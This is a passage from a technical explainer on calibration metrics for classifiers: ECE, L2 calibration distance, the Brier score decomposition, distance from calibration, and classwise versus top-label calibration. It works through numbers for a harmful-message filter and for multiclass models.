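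Finally, a difference between groups may not affect any decision. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) shows that how much grouping loss harms decisions depends on where the true probabilities lie relative to the threshold for acting. Suppose someone accepts an answer from the two-task model whenever its confidence is at least t. As in the blocking example, the penalty is t for accepting a wrong answer and 1 − t for rejecting a right one.

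- If t is 0.5, the model's confidence of 0.8 leads to accepting everything. That is the right decision for both tasks, so the grouping loss costs nothing.
- If t is 0.75, it would be better to reject the answers to task B. Accepting them costs an extra 0.10 each, or 0.05 per question over both tasks.
- If t is 0.8, the extra cost is 0.075 per question, which is the most that a grouping loss of 0.0225 can cost.

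Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested their theory with six language models on 14 hate-speech datasets. Isotonic regression improved decisions more than any other recalibration method, including newer and more elaborate ones. Fine-tuning the model, or training a second model on its inputs and scores, improved decisions further. An estimate of how much grouping loss worsened decisions explained about half of the variation in these further gains, while ECE and the L2 calibration distance each explained a tenth or less.

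## The L2 calibration distance and what squaring adds

In ECE, one message with a gap of 0.45 counts as much as 90 messages with a gap of 0.005. If we square the gaps before averaging them, it counts as much as 8,100. The L2 calibration distance is the square root of the average squared gap, which puts it back on the probability scale.

For the filter, the average squared gap is

0.90 × 0.005² + 0.05 × 0.15² + 0.025 × 0.30² + 0.015 × 0.45² + 0.01 × 0.45² ≈ 0.0085

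and its square root is 0.092, three times the ECE of 0.031. The 250 messages with scores above 0.6 account for 37% of the ECE and 60% of the average squared gap. The 9,000 messages in the lowest bin account for 15% of the ECE and only 0.3% of the average squared gap.

### One family of measures

ECE and the L2 distance differ only in an exponent, p:

CE_p = (Σ (n_b / n) × |gap_b|^p)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is ECE, and with p = 2 it is the weighted L2 distance. As p grows, the largest gap increasingly dominates the sum, and in the limit the result is the largest gap in any bin, called the maximum calibration error. For the filter, the formula gives 0.19 at p = 4, 0.31 at p = 10 and 0.43 at p = 100, approaching the maximum of 0.45. Gopalan and Hu point out that the error never falls as p increases, so ECE is always the smallest of the three and the maximum calibration error is the largest.

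Hardly anyone uses other exponents, according to Lane. The *Calibration Error* page in the manual for TorchMetrics, a software library for evaluating models, lists only these three.

### Counting every part of the scale equally

The weighted L2 distance still weights each bin by its share of the cases. The unweighted L2 distance uses the bin's width instead:

unweighted L2 = √(Σ width_b × gap_b²)

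The widths add up to 1, so the unweighted distance estimates the square root of the average squared gap along the probability scale, √∫(C(s) − s)² ds, where C(s) is the height of the calibration curve at score s. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues define the sum under the root. The filter's five bins are each 0.2 wide, so the sum is 0.2 × (0.005² + 0.15² + 0.30² + 0.45² + 0.45²) ≈ 0.104, and its square root, the unweighted distance, is about 0.322.

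The calibration curve is undefined where there are no scores, so computing the unweighted distance requires a rule for empty stretches. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues measure a bin's width from its own lowest score to the lowest score in the next bin, which assigns any empty stretch to the bin before it. The manual for an R package on CRAN describes a similar measure, based on absolute gaps, that leaves out empty bins.

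These choices can change the distance a lot. With the five equal-mass bins from earlier, where one bin covers nearly the whole scale, the filter's unweighted distance falls from 0.322 to 0.13. The weighted distance falls from 0.092 to 0.060, and ECE doesn't change.

### The same name for different numbers

Authors use similar names for quantities that differ in their weights and in whether they include a square root. The last column shows what each formula gives for the filter's five gaps.

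| Source | Name | Square root? | Weights | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | calibration error | yes | cases | 0.092 |
| TorchMetrics | root mean square calibration error | yes | cases | 0.092 |
| *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* | ℓ2-ECE | no | cases | 0.0085 |
| Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues | ECE² | no | bin width | 0.104 |

(The 2 in "ECE²" is only a label and doesn't mean that the ECE is squared. The square of the filter's ECE is 0.0009.) Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions for language models, reports the root mean square version.

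The L2 distance is never smaller than ECE, but leaving out the square root reverses this order. Gaps are never larger than 1, so squaring never makes them larger, and Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues prove that their sum of squared gaps never exceeds the corresponding sum of absolute gaps. A reader who compares an "ℓ2-ECE" of 0.0085 from one paper with an ECE of 0.031 from another might conclude that the first model is better calibrated, but both numbers could describe the same model.

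Some abbreviations are also ambiguous. "MCE" usually stands for maximum calibration error, but Kumar and colleagues use it for marginal calibration error, which covers the probabilities of all classes. "ACE" means average calibration error in the CRAN manual, but in Lane's review it means adaptive calibration error, which uses equal-mass bins.

### What ECE and L2 reveal together

The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. If the quantity is the absolute gap, the average of its square is L2² and its average is ECE, so

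L2² = ECE² + variance of the absolute gap

For the filter, this is 0.0085 = 0.0009 + 0.0075. Nearly all of the squared distance comes from differences between the gaps.

If L2 equals ECE, the variance of the gap sizes is zero, so every gap has the same size. This can happen because all scores are shifted by the same amount, or because equal-sized gaps have opposite signs in different bins. The absolute difference between the mean prediction and the base rate distinguishes these cases, because it equals ECE only if no gaps have opposite signs.

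There is also an upper limit. If M is the largest gap, then no squared gap is larger than M times the gap itself. Averaging over all cases gives L2² ≤ M × ECE, and therefore

ECE ≤ L2 ≤ √(ECE × M)

For the filter, these are 0.031, 0.092 and 0.118. L2 reaches the upper limit when every gap is either zero or M, so an L2 far above ECE means the error is concentrated in a small share of the cases.

Someone who knows only the ECE and the L2 distance can use this limit to estimate the size of the worst errors. Rearranging it gives M ≥ L2²/ECE, so for the filter some bin must have a gap of at least 0.275. If all the error were in one group of messages with equal gaps, that group would hold (ECE/L2)² of the messages, or 11%, and its gap would be 0.275. The actual figures are close to this, as 10% of the messages have scores above 0.2 and their average gap is 0.26. The ECE and the L2 distance must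 come from the same bins.

### Rare errors still count for little

Squaring makes rare, large errors count for more, but the weighted L2 distance still discounts them. A gap g on a share w of the cases, with no gap elsewhere, gives an ECE of g × w and an L2 distance of g × √w. A gap of 0.8 on 1% of the cases therefore gives an ECE of 0.008 and an L2 distance of 0.08. Many people would accept an L2 distance of 0.08, and a model whose every score was 0.08 too high would have the same distance.

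The table compares the filter with three other cases, using five equal-width bins each time.

| Case | ECE | Weighted L2 | Unweighted L2 | Maximum gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter | 0.031 | 0.092 | 0.322 | 0.45 |
| Every score 0.05 too high | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A gap of 0.8 in one bin with 1% of cases | 0.008 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| One harmless message in 10,000 scored 0.95, alone in its bin | 0.0001 | 0.0095 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

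The filter has a lower ECE than the model whose scores are all 0.05 too high, but it does worse on the other three measures. For a site that blocks messages scoring above 0.6, the evenly shifted model would be far better calibrated at the scores that matter. But adding up the filter's scores would give a closer estimate of the total number of harmful messages.

The last row shows the problem with ignoring how many cases a bin holds. One message provides almost no evidence about calibration, since even a perfectly calibrated filter gives some harmless messages a score of 0.95. But here one message produces the worst unweighted distance and the worst maximum gap in the table.

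Like ECE, the L2 distance bounds the error in any range made up of whole bins. If the range holds a share w of the cases, the root of its average squared gap is at most L2/√w. Guaranteeing a gap of no more than 0.05 among the top 1% of messages therefore requires an L2 distance of 0.005 or less. This is ten times the ECE that the same guarantee requires, but 10,000 messages are still too few to establish it, because even a perfectly calibrated filter would typically have a measured L2 distance of about 0.008 by chance.

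### The Brier score contains the squared distance

The weighted L2 distance is older than machine learning's interest in calibration. In *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is the average squared gap, so it equals the square of the weighted L2 distance. Despite the name, lower is better.
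- Resolution is the average squared difference between the observed frequency in each bin and the base rate. It is high when the scores separate cases with different frequencies.
- Uncertainty is the base rate times 1 minus the base rate, and doesn't depend on the forecasts.

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, shows that the same parts come from comparing the Brier scores of three forecasts. For the filter, if every message has the mean score of its bin, they are:

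| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The filter's own scores | 0.0359 |
| The base rate, 0.033, for every message | 0.0319 |
| The observed frequency in each message's bin | 0.0274 |

Reliability is the reduction in Brier score from replacing the filter's scores with the observed frequencies, 0.0359 − 0.0274 = 0.0085. Resolution is the reduction from predicting those frequencies instead of the base rate, 0.0319 − 0.0274 = 0.0045. Uncertainty is the Brier score from always predicting the base rate, 0.0319.

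By this measure, the filter is worse than a forecaster who ignores the messages and always predicts 3.3%. Its ability to separate harmful messages from harmless ones improves the result by only 0.0045, while its miscalibration worsens it by 0.0085. The ECE of 0.031 doesn't show this. Correcting the filter's scores would make it better than that forecaster without changing how it ranks messages.

#### When scores in a bin differ

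The three parts add up to the Brier score only if all the scores in each bin are identical. For bins with mixed scores, Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe derive two further terms in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (2008). They add the within-bin variance of the scores and subtract twice the within-bin covariance of scores and outcomes.

In the earlier version of the filter, 8,000 messages in the lowest bin score 0.005 and 1,000 score 0.14, with 1.5% harmful at either score. The Brier score is 0.0375, but the three binned parts still add up to 0.0359, because the bin's mean and frequency haven't changed. The missing 0.0016 comes from the variance of the scores within the bin. The covariance is zero here because the harmful share is the same at both scores. In Stephenson and colleagues' example of 4,928 forecasts of Pacific sea temperatures, the three parts instead added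 up to more than the true Brier score of 0.19, by as much as 25% when there were few bins.

Stephenson and colleagues add the extra terms to resolution, because a one-to-one correction of the scores can't easily remove them. Siegert instead includes them in reliability, which he computes as the difference between the Brier scores before and after correction. For the filter, this gives a reliability of 0.0101. Its square root, 0.100, is the L2 distance we would get by giving each score its own bin, so here his method recovers the error that the bin had hidden.

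Avoiding bins altogether doesn't work either. Lane notes that if every score is different and none are pooled, resolution and uncertainty cancel, so reliability equals the Brier score.

The L2 distance can be bounded without bins. It is at most the square root of the Brier score, because the squared L2 distance is one part of that score and the remainder can't be negative. It is at least the absolute difference between the mean prediction and the base rate, because that difference can't exceed ECE, and ECE can't exceed L2. For the filter, L2 therefore lies between 0.031 and 0.189, which is a wide range.

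### Why square the gaps?

Squaring penalizes large errors in a way that follows from a simple model of how people use probabilities. In the blocking example, a wrong score causes a loss only if the threshold lies between the score and the true frequency. The expected loss is then the distance from the threshold to the true frequency.

Now suppose many sites use the same filter, with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1. When a gap is larger, more thresholds fall inside it and the average loss at those thresholds is greater. For a gap g, the average loss over all the sites is g²/2. Averaged over all messages, the loss is L2²/2, which is 0.0042 for the filter, compared with 0.0055 at the threshold of 0.6 used earlier.

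Gopalan and Hu give a related result for someone who chooses a number between 0 and 1 and receives a penalty equal to its squared distance from the outcome. Trusting the scores instead of correcting them first increases the penalty by exactly L2².

They also consider the worst case over every possible decision with payoffs between 0 and 1. This is the Calibration Decision Loss mentioned earlier, and they prove that

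L2² ≤ worst-case loss ≤ 2 × ECE

The factor of 2 appears because each kind of mistake can now carry a penalty of up to 1, whereas the two penalties in the blocking example add up to 1. For the filter, the limits are 0.0085 and 0.0615. The actual worst case is 0.021, for a site that blocks at 0.5 and penalizes both mistakes equally.

Neither ECE nor L2 determines where the loss falls between these limits. Suppose two models both have an ECE and an L2 distance of 0.05. The first always predicts 50% for an event that happens 55% of the time. Someone who bets on the likelier outcome could lose by trusting it, and the worst-case loss is 0.10. The second spreads its scores evenly from 0.05 to 1, and each is 0.05 too high. Its worst-case loss is less than 0.003, because only a few scores are close enough to any one threshold to end up on the wrong side of it. These are Gopalan and Hu's examples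 with the error set to 0.05, and they show that scores clustered around a threshold can lead to much larger losses than spread-out scores.

### Two other meanings of "distance"

The L2 calibration distance uses vertical gaps from the diagonal, and "L2" refers only to how it combines them. A point's perpendicular distance from the diagonal, the usual distance in geometry, is its vertical gap divided by √2. Using perpendicular distances would reduce the filter's L2 distance from 0.092 to 0.065, but it would add no information because every model's result would shrink by the same factor.

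"Distance from calibration" is a different measure. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, define it as the smallest average change to a model's predictions that would make the model perfectly calibrated:

dCE(f) = min E|f(X) − g(X)|, over all perfectly calibrated predictors g

The distance from calibration was proposed because ECE can jump when predictions barely change. Suppose half of all messages are harmful and a filter gives every message a score of 0.5, so it is perfectly calibrated. Now add 0.001 to the score of each harmful message and subtract 0.001 from the score of each harmless one. Every message scored 0.501 is harmful and every message scored 0.499 is harmless, so the gap between the score and the fraction of harmful messages is 0.499 in both groups. The ECE jumps from 0 to 0.499. The L2 distance does too, because squaring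 makes no difference when all the gaps are the same size. The distance from calibration is at most 0.001, since moving each score back by 0.001 restores perfect calibration.

Binning doesn't solve this. The binned ECE is about 0.5 if there is a bin boundary at 0.5 and 0 if there isn't, as with the earlier scores between 0.49 and 0.51.

For the filter, the distance from calibration is no smaller than ECE. Any calibrated predictor has a mean equal to the base rate, and the filter's mean prediction differs from the base rate by 0.031, so calibrating the filter requires changing its scores by at least 0.031 on average. If all the scores in a bin are identical, replacing each score with its bin's observed frequency changes them by exactly that average amount. The two measures can therefore differ only when some scores are too high and others too low.

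#### Can anyone measure it?

The distance from calibration is hard to compute. The nearest calibrated predictor may give different scores to two messages that originally had the same score, so finding it requires the messages, not just their scores and labels. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) adds that the set of calibrated predictors is not convex, which rules out many standard search methods.

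Scores and labels alone can only bound the distance from below and above. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) describes a lower and an upper version of the distance, and repeats a proof that no method can use this data to estimate the true distance to better than a quadratic factor. Roughly, this means a model with a distance of 0.01 and one with a distance of 0.1 can be impossible to tell apart from their scores and labels.

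Błasiok and colleagues identify three substitutes that are easier to compute. One is smooth calibration error, which is always within a factor of two of the lower version. Each case's label minus score is multiplied by a weight between −1 and 1 that depends on the score, and the smooth calibration error is the largest average that any allowed choice of weights can produce. The weights must change gradually with the score, so scores of 0.499 and 0.501 get nearly equal weights and their errors offset each other. If the weights could change freely, the result would be ECE.

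For people who want to keep using bins, Błasiok and colleagues suggest adding the width of the widest bin to the binned ECE. The sum is an upper bound on the distance from calibration. With the filter's five bins the bound is 0.23, which is weak, but narrower bins would lower it if they left the ECE about the same.

It's debatable whether a calibration measure should ignore tiny changes to the scores. A difference of 0.001 may be due to rounding, and it would be strange if rounding could ruin a model's calibration. But a small distance from calibration offers little protection to people who act on the scores. The earlier model that predicted only 0.74 and 0.76 was within 0.01 of perfect calibration, yet anyone using a threshold of 0.75 would have been wrong in every case. Gopalan and Hu note that low smooth calibration error limits the losses of people who add some randomness to their decisions,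 but an error of ε only guarantees that the loss is at most on the order of √ε, or about 0.1 for an error of 0.01.

### Which one to report

The usual complaint about squaring is that it makes the number harder to interpret. "The scores are off by 3 points on average" correctly describes the filter's ECE. An L2 distance of 0.092 has no equally simple description, and a reader who mistakes it for the average error will think that error is three times as large as it is. Pavlovic suggests that people may keep using ECE despite the arguments against it because it is easy, intuitive and good enough for most uses.

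This is a good reason to report ECE, but a weaker reason to report only ECE. The filter's ECE is easy to put into words, but no bin has a gap close to that size. The squared distance is also easy to interpret, since it is how much correcting the scores would improve the Brier score.

That connection also makes the squared distance easier to estimate. An evaluator can estimate it by correcting the scores with any good method and measuring how much the Brier score improves on new cases. *V-ECE* notes that this approach works for the squared error but not for ECE. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) argues that a calibration loss derived from scores like the Brier score is better than ECE on theoretical and empirical grounds. L2 may also be better at detecting miscalibration. Lane cites experiments on synthetic data in which statistical tests based on L2 missed fewer miscalibrated models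 than tests based on ECE.

Lane considers the maximum gap potentially the most suitable measure for safety-critical uses, where the worst case matters at any level of confidence, but warns that it is very sensitive to where the bins lie, especially on small test sets. *Socrates Loss* (2026), a paper on training better-calibrated classifiers, omits it because sparse bins and rare events can dominate it. Reporting the number of cases in the worst bin next to its gap is the sensible compromise. For the filter, a gap of 0.45 on 100 messages is strong evidence of a problem, while a gap of 0.95 on one message is not.

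The unweighted L2 distance is most useful when the model will face a different mix of cases from the test set. If 20% of messages scored above 0.6, as on the forum in the earlier example, the filter's weighted distance would rise from 0.092 to 0.21. The unweighted distance would stay at 0.322 if the gap in each bin stayed the same, so an evaluator could have used it to see the problem in advance. It is reliable only when every bin has enough cases, and an evaluator who expects such a change can get them by labeling extra high-scoring messages.

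## Measuring calibration class by class and task by task

The filter makes one yes-or-no prediction, so a single curve describes its calibration. A model that sorts images into 100 classes gives each image 100 probabilities, and an evaluator has to decide which of them to check. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving car whose classifier puts a 90% probability on "no creature" ahead. The car should respond differently depending on whether the other 10% is for a person or an animal. A measure based only on the most probable class can't distinguish the two predictions.

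### Three definitions

With more than two classes, calibration can mean three things:

- **Top-label calibration** covers only the model's first choice. When the first choice has a probability of 0.6, it must be right 60% of the time.
- **Classwise calibration** covers each class separately. Of all the images with a probability of 0.3 for "cat", 30% must show cats, whether or not "cat" was the first choice. If f_k(X) is the probability for class k, the condition is P(Y = k | f_k(X)) = f_k(X) for every k.
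- **Full calibration** covers the whole list of probabilities at once. Of all the images with the list (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), 60% must belong to class 1, 30% to class 2 and 10% to class 3. The condition is P(Y = k | f(X)) = f_k(X) for every k, where f(X) is the whole list.

Vaicenavicius and colleagues constructed a classifier that meets the first two conditions and fails the last. It gives six different lists, equally often. Each row below is one list, and each cell shows the predicted probability followed by the true frequency:

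| Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 → 0.2 | 0.3 → 0.2 | 0.6 → 0.6 |
| 0.1 → 0 | 0.6 → 0.7 | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| 0.3 → 0.2 | 0.1 → 0.2 | 0.6 → 0.6 |
| 0.3 → 0.4 | 0.6 → 0.5 | 0.1 → 0.1 |
| 0.6 → 0.7 | 0.1 → 0 | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| 0.6 → 0.5 | 0.3 → 0.4 | 0.1 → 0.1 |

The model always gives its first choice a probability of 0.6. That choice is right 60%, 70%, 60%, 50%, 70% and 50% of the time in the six rows, which averages 60%, so the model is top-label calibrated. It is also classwise calibrated. For example, class 1 has a probability of 0.1 in the first two rows, where its true frequencies are 0.2 and 0, which average 0.1. But every list is wrong by 0.1 for two of its classes. If class 1 were a dangerous disease, a doctor who read the whole list could rule it out in the second row and double its probability in the first.

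Full calibration implies both classwise and top-label calibration. Lane describes classwise calibration as more restrictive than top-label calibration, but a model can be classwise calibrated without being top-label calibrated. Suppose a model has four classes. In half of its predictions, it gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the true frequencies are 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. In the other half, it gives them 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, and the true frequencies are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. If every class takes every position equally often in each half, the errors at 0.4 and at 0.1 cancel and the model is classwise calibrated. Yet when its first choice has a probability of 0.4, it is right only 30% of the time. The errors can't cancel this way if the first choice always has a probability above 0.5, because then no other class can have the same score.

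When there are only two classes, classwise and full calibration are equivalent but top-label calibration is still weaker, although Vaicenavicius and colleagues write that all three are equivalent. Suppose a filter gives half of its messages a score of 0.8, and 70% of these are harmful. It gives the other half a score of 0.2, and 10% of these are harmful. Both scores are 0.1 too high, so the filter is neither classwise nor fully calibrated. It is still top-label calibrated, because its confidence in its answer is always 0.8 and it is right 80% of the time overall (70% when it answers "harmful" and 90% when it answers "harmless").

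Few people measure full calibration, because there are too many possible lists of probabilities. With three classes, there are 66 ways to divide 100% among them in steps of 10%. With ten classes there are 92,378, so nearly all bins would be empty. Vaicenavicius and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into three groups, which let them draw a two-dimensional diagram. *V-ECE* avoids bins by training a second model to correct the whole list and measuring how much the correction helps on new cases. This estimate is on average no higher than the true error, and it was the most accurate of the five multiclass methods the paper compared.

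### One yes-or-no question per class

To measure calibration for the class "cat", an evaluator labels each image 1 if it shows a cat and 0 if it doesn't, and uses the model's probability for "cat" as the score. The class then has its own calibration curve, base rate, ECE and L2 distance. A model with 100 classes has 100 curves, each based on the whole test set.

The filter has one curve for "harmful" and one for "harmless". The second is the first rotated by half a turn, so the point at a score of 0.95 and a frequency of 0.50 moves to a score of 0.05 and a frequency of 0.50. Each gap between score and frequency stays the same size but changes sign. Both classes therefore have an ECE of 0.031 and an L2 distance of 0.092, and averaging across the classes gives the same values.

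**Classwise ECE** is usually the plain mean of the classes' ECEs. Lane also lists a version that weights each class by its number of cases. *h-calibration* (2025) gives a general formula that sums the classes' ECEs without dividing by the number of classes, although the version it describes as most common does divide. With 100 classes, the sum is 100 times the mean.

Kumar and colleagues define the **marginal calibration error**, which combines the classes' L2 distances:

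marginal calibration error = √(Σ w_k × L2_k²)

The weight w_k is the importance of class k, and it is 1/K if all K classes are equally important. Their example is a diagnosis with a 50% chance of a benign tumor, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of one of many other conditions. A doctor needs the 10% to be right even though the aggressive cancer is not the most likely diagnosis. Suppose the L2 distances for these three classes are 0.02, 0.15 and 0.03. The marginal error is 0.089 with equal weights, and 0.135 with a weight of 0.8 on the aggressive cancer and 0.1 on each of the others.

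Lane's formula for the same measure takes the square root within each class before averaging. With equal weights, it would give 0.067 for the diagnosis instead of 0.089. Kumar and colleagues average before taking the root, which can't give a lower result.

A third option is to put the probabilities of all classes into one set of bins, so that each image counts once for every class. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) calls a model that passes this test class-aggregated calibrated and notes that classwise calibration implies it. The reverse doesn't hold, because if a score of 0.3 is too high for cats and too low for dogs by the same amount, the errors cancel in the shared bin, just as they do when an evaluator pools two tasks.

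### How 100 classes dilute an error

Suppose a model sorts images into 100 equally common classes. It always gives its first choice a probability of 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 evenly among the rest. That choice is right 70% of the time, and when it is wrong, the true class is equally likely to be any of the other 99. Each class is the first choice equally often.

The top-label ECE is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, which most people would consider very poor. For any one class, the yes-or-no version looks like this:

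| | Share of images | Predicted probability | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The class is the first choice | 1% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| The class is not the first choice | 99% | 0.00101 | 0.00303 | −0.00202 |

The class's ECE is 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.00202 = 0.004. All the classes are alike, so the mean classwise ECE is also 0.004, a fiftieth of the top-label figure. Every class still has the gap of 0.2, but only in 1% of its probabilities. The other 99% are too low by a factor of three, but they are so small that this is a gap of only 0.00202.

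A model of this kind with K classes and a top-label gap of g has a classwise ECE of 2g/K. If the model were always certain and always wrong, g would be 1, so with 100 classes its classwise ECE would be 0.02. That is the maximum for any model with 100 classes, because the errors in a list of probabilities can't add up to more than 2. A classwise ECE of 0.004 is therefore a fifth of the maximum, but a reader who doesn't know the maximum will probably think it's a good result.

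The L2 distance for each class is √(0.01 × 0.2² + 0.99 × 0.00202²) ≈ 0.020. This is five times the classwise ECE but still only a tenth of the top-label error. The cases where the class is the first choice account for half of its ECE and 99% of its average squared gap, so squaring nearly removes the influence of the tiny probabilities. It doesn't remove the 1% weight on the large gap. The general formula is g/√(K − 1), so the L2 distance shrinks with the square root of the number of classes, while ECE shrinks with the number itself:

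| Classes | Top-label ECE | Mean classwise ECE | Classwise L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.067 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.0004 | 0.0063 |

A reader with both classwise figures could tell that something was wrong, because the largest gap is at least L2²/ECE, as the previous section showed. Here that bound is 0.0004/0.004 = 0.1, which is half the true gap but far more than a reader would guess from either figure alone.

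Comparing average probabilities with base rates would not help. Lane lists a measure that averages the absolute difference between each class's mean predicted probability and its base rate. For this model, this measure is exactly 0, because each class has a mean probability of 0.01 and makes up 1% of the images.

Summing the class ECEs instead of averaging them removes the dilution. The 100 class ECEs add up to 0.4, and half of that is 0.2, the same as the top-label error. For the filter, half the sum over its two classes is 0.031, the same as its ordinary ECE. Half the sum never exceeds 1, so it is better for comparing models with different numbers of classes, although it also adds up the sampling noise from every class.

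TorchMetrics can also cause confusion, because its calibration error is a top-label measure. Its L2 option would give 0.2 for this model, not 0.020.

### Static, adaptive and thresholded error

Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, argued that ECE ignores too many of a model's probabilities, and proposed three replacements:

- **Static calibration error** is the mean classwise ECE with equal-width bins.
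- **Adaptive calibration error** is the same with equal-mass bins, chosen separately for each class.
- **Thresholded adaptive calibration error** also leaves out every probability below a cutoff, such as 0.01.

The choice matters a lot for the model with 100 classes. With 15 equal-mass bins, the top bin for each class holds 6.7% of the images, but the class is the first choice for only 1%. The large gap shares a bin with many tiny ones, so the L2 distance falls from 0.020 to about 0.008. The adaptive error is still about 0.004. With a cutoff of 0.01, only the first choices remain, and the thresholded error is 0.2. However, it would also be 0.2 if the model had put the remaining 10% on the wrong classes, provided that no class got more than 0.01.

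To show that the probabilities ECE ignores can matter, Nixon and colleagues trained simple classifiers of handwritten digits, replacing a larger share of the training labels with random ones each time. As that share grew, the models became less certain and ECE left out a larger share of the sizeable probabilities. They also plotted the error of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 for each class and found differences between classes that a top-label figure can't show.

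Their main experiment covered five choices: equal-width or equal-mass bins, first choices or all probabilities, classes separate or together, a cutoff of 0.01 or none, and absolute or squared gaps. Combining these gives 32 measures. They corrected one network's probabilities on CIFAR-10 with eight recalibration methods and ranked the methods by each measure. These are the ranks of four of them:

| Method | ECE | Static | Static, squared gaps | Adaptive | Thresholded adaptive |
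|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Histogram binning, by class | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Isotonic regression | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Vector scaling | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 |

Histogram binning replaces each score with the observed frequency in its bin, and vector scaling is a version of temperature scaling with separate numbers for each class. Temperature scaling was the best of the eight methods by ECE but the second worst by thresholded adaptive error. Scoring every class also moved histogram binning by class from sixth to first, but squaring the gaps dropped it to fifth.

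Nixon and colleagues recommend treating classes separately, using equal-mass bins and squaring the gaps. Their evidence for squaring is mixed. Measures with squared gaps agreed with one another more than those with absolute gaps on CIFAR-10 and on a set of clothing images, but less on handwritten digits. Rankings based on squared gaps also changed more when the number of bins changed. Agreement between measures doesn't establish that any of them is right. According to Lane, the inventors of these measures prefer the adaptive error in general and the thresholded one when there are more than 100 classes. The example above supports using the thresholded error when there are that many classes.

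### Do recalibration methods change rank?

A method that lowers top-label ECE can leave most of the error in individual classes. Nixon and colleagues also computed a class-conditional ECE, which still uses only the top prediction for each input but bins these predictions separately for each class. On CIFAR-10, ordinary histogram binning reduced ECE by 71%, from 0.024 to 0.007, but class-conditional ECE by only 30%, from 0.030 to 0.021. On ImageNet, the reductions were 78% and 19%. The ImageNet comparison is less reliable because the validation set has only 50 images per class, and no correction can remove the resulting noise.

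Kumar and colleagues cite two studies in which temperature scaling beat vector scaling on top-label calibration but lost to it when calibration was measured across every class. In Nixon and colleagues' experiment, temperature scaling beat vector scaling on both measures. So the ranking often depends on which probabilities are measured, but not in a consistent direction. Nixon and colleagues' rankings come from one network on one image dataset, and their paper gives no margins of error.

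In *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023) computed 102 calibration measurements for 117,702 image networks. Most types of measure, including ECE and the Brier score, ranked the networks similarly. Rankings by classwise error were less similar to the rest, and on a 120-class version of ImageNet, classwise error with equal-mass bins was negatively correlated with other widely used measures. They conclude that this last measure may be unreliable, and suggest that its widest bin covers too broad a range of probabilities.

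The dilution in the 100-class example is a likely reason. With 120 classes, each class is the top prediction for less than 1% of images on average, so equal-mass bins mix these predictions with much smaller probabilities. But disagreement with top-label measures is weak evidence against classwise error in general, since the two are meant to measure different things. The study also seems to conflict with Nixon and colleagues, who found unstable rankings. This may be because Nixon and colleagues compared eight corrected versions of the same network, which differ much less than thousands of separate designs do.

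The Brier score ranking by Berta and colleagues, mentioned earlier, also differs sharply from a ranking by ECE. In their largest set of yes-or-no tasks, they compared 19 methods with leaving the scores alone. Equal-mass histogram binning reduced ECE the most and came last on the Brier score. Kumar and colleagues' own method, which fits a smooth curve and then bins the result, was third on ECE and second to last on the Brier score. (The average differences in Brier score were small compared with their uncertainty.)

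One way to calibrate a classifier with many classes is to correct each class separately. Berta and colleagues tried five methods of doing this on eight ImageNet models. Four made the Brier score worse, and the fifth, Platt scaling, improved it less than temperature scaling did. Two difficulties are that each class has few positive examples and that the corrected probabilities no longer add up to 1. Rescaling them to add up to 1 undoes part of the correction. For example, it changes corrected probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.58, 0.25 and 0.17. With only three classes, correcting each one separately with a smooth curve did at least as well as the best method that handles all classes together, but it fell behind as the number of classes grew.

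Even with two classes, the ranking of calibration methods depends on the measure. Manokhin and Grønhaug found that isotonic regression reduced the Brier score by 3.7% on average but slightly increased log-loss. In Berta and colleagues' largest two-class benchmark, it also improved the Brier score on average but came last on log-loss. Isotonic regression can produce probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which log-loss penalizes extremely heavily when they are wrong. In Manokhin and Grønhaug's study, Venn–Abers prediction and beta calibration gave the largest average reductions in log-loss, about 14%. But beta calibration improved log-loss in only 67% of cases, and Platt scaling improved it in half.

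### Does good calibration on one task carry over to another?

Tao and colleagues trained each of their network designs separately on three image datasets. A design's ECE rank on CIFAR-10 only weakly predicted its rank on CIFAR-100 and did not predict its rank on the 120-class set. Among the 1,000 most accurate designs, the ranks on CIFAR-10 and the 120-class set were negatively correlated. Because the weights differed for each dataset, these results are evidence about designs rather than individual trained networks.

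A fixed model's calibration also varies with the data. The older image networks that Hekler and colleagues tested had a higher ECE on a newer version of ImageNet, and Mistral-7B's calibration on birth dates depended heavily on people's nationality.

### Combining the results

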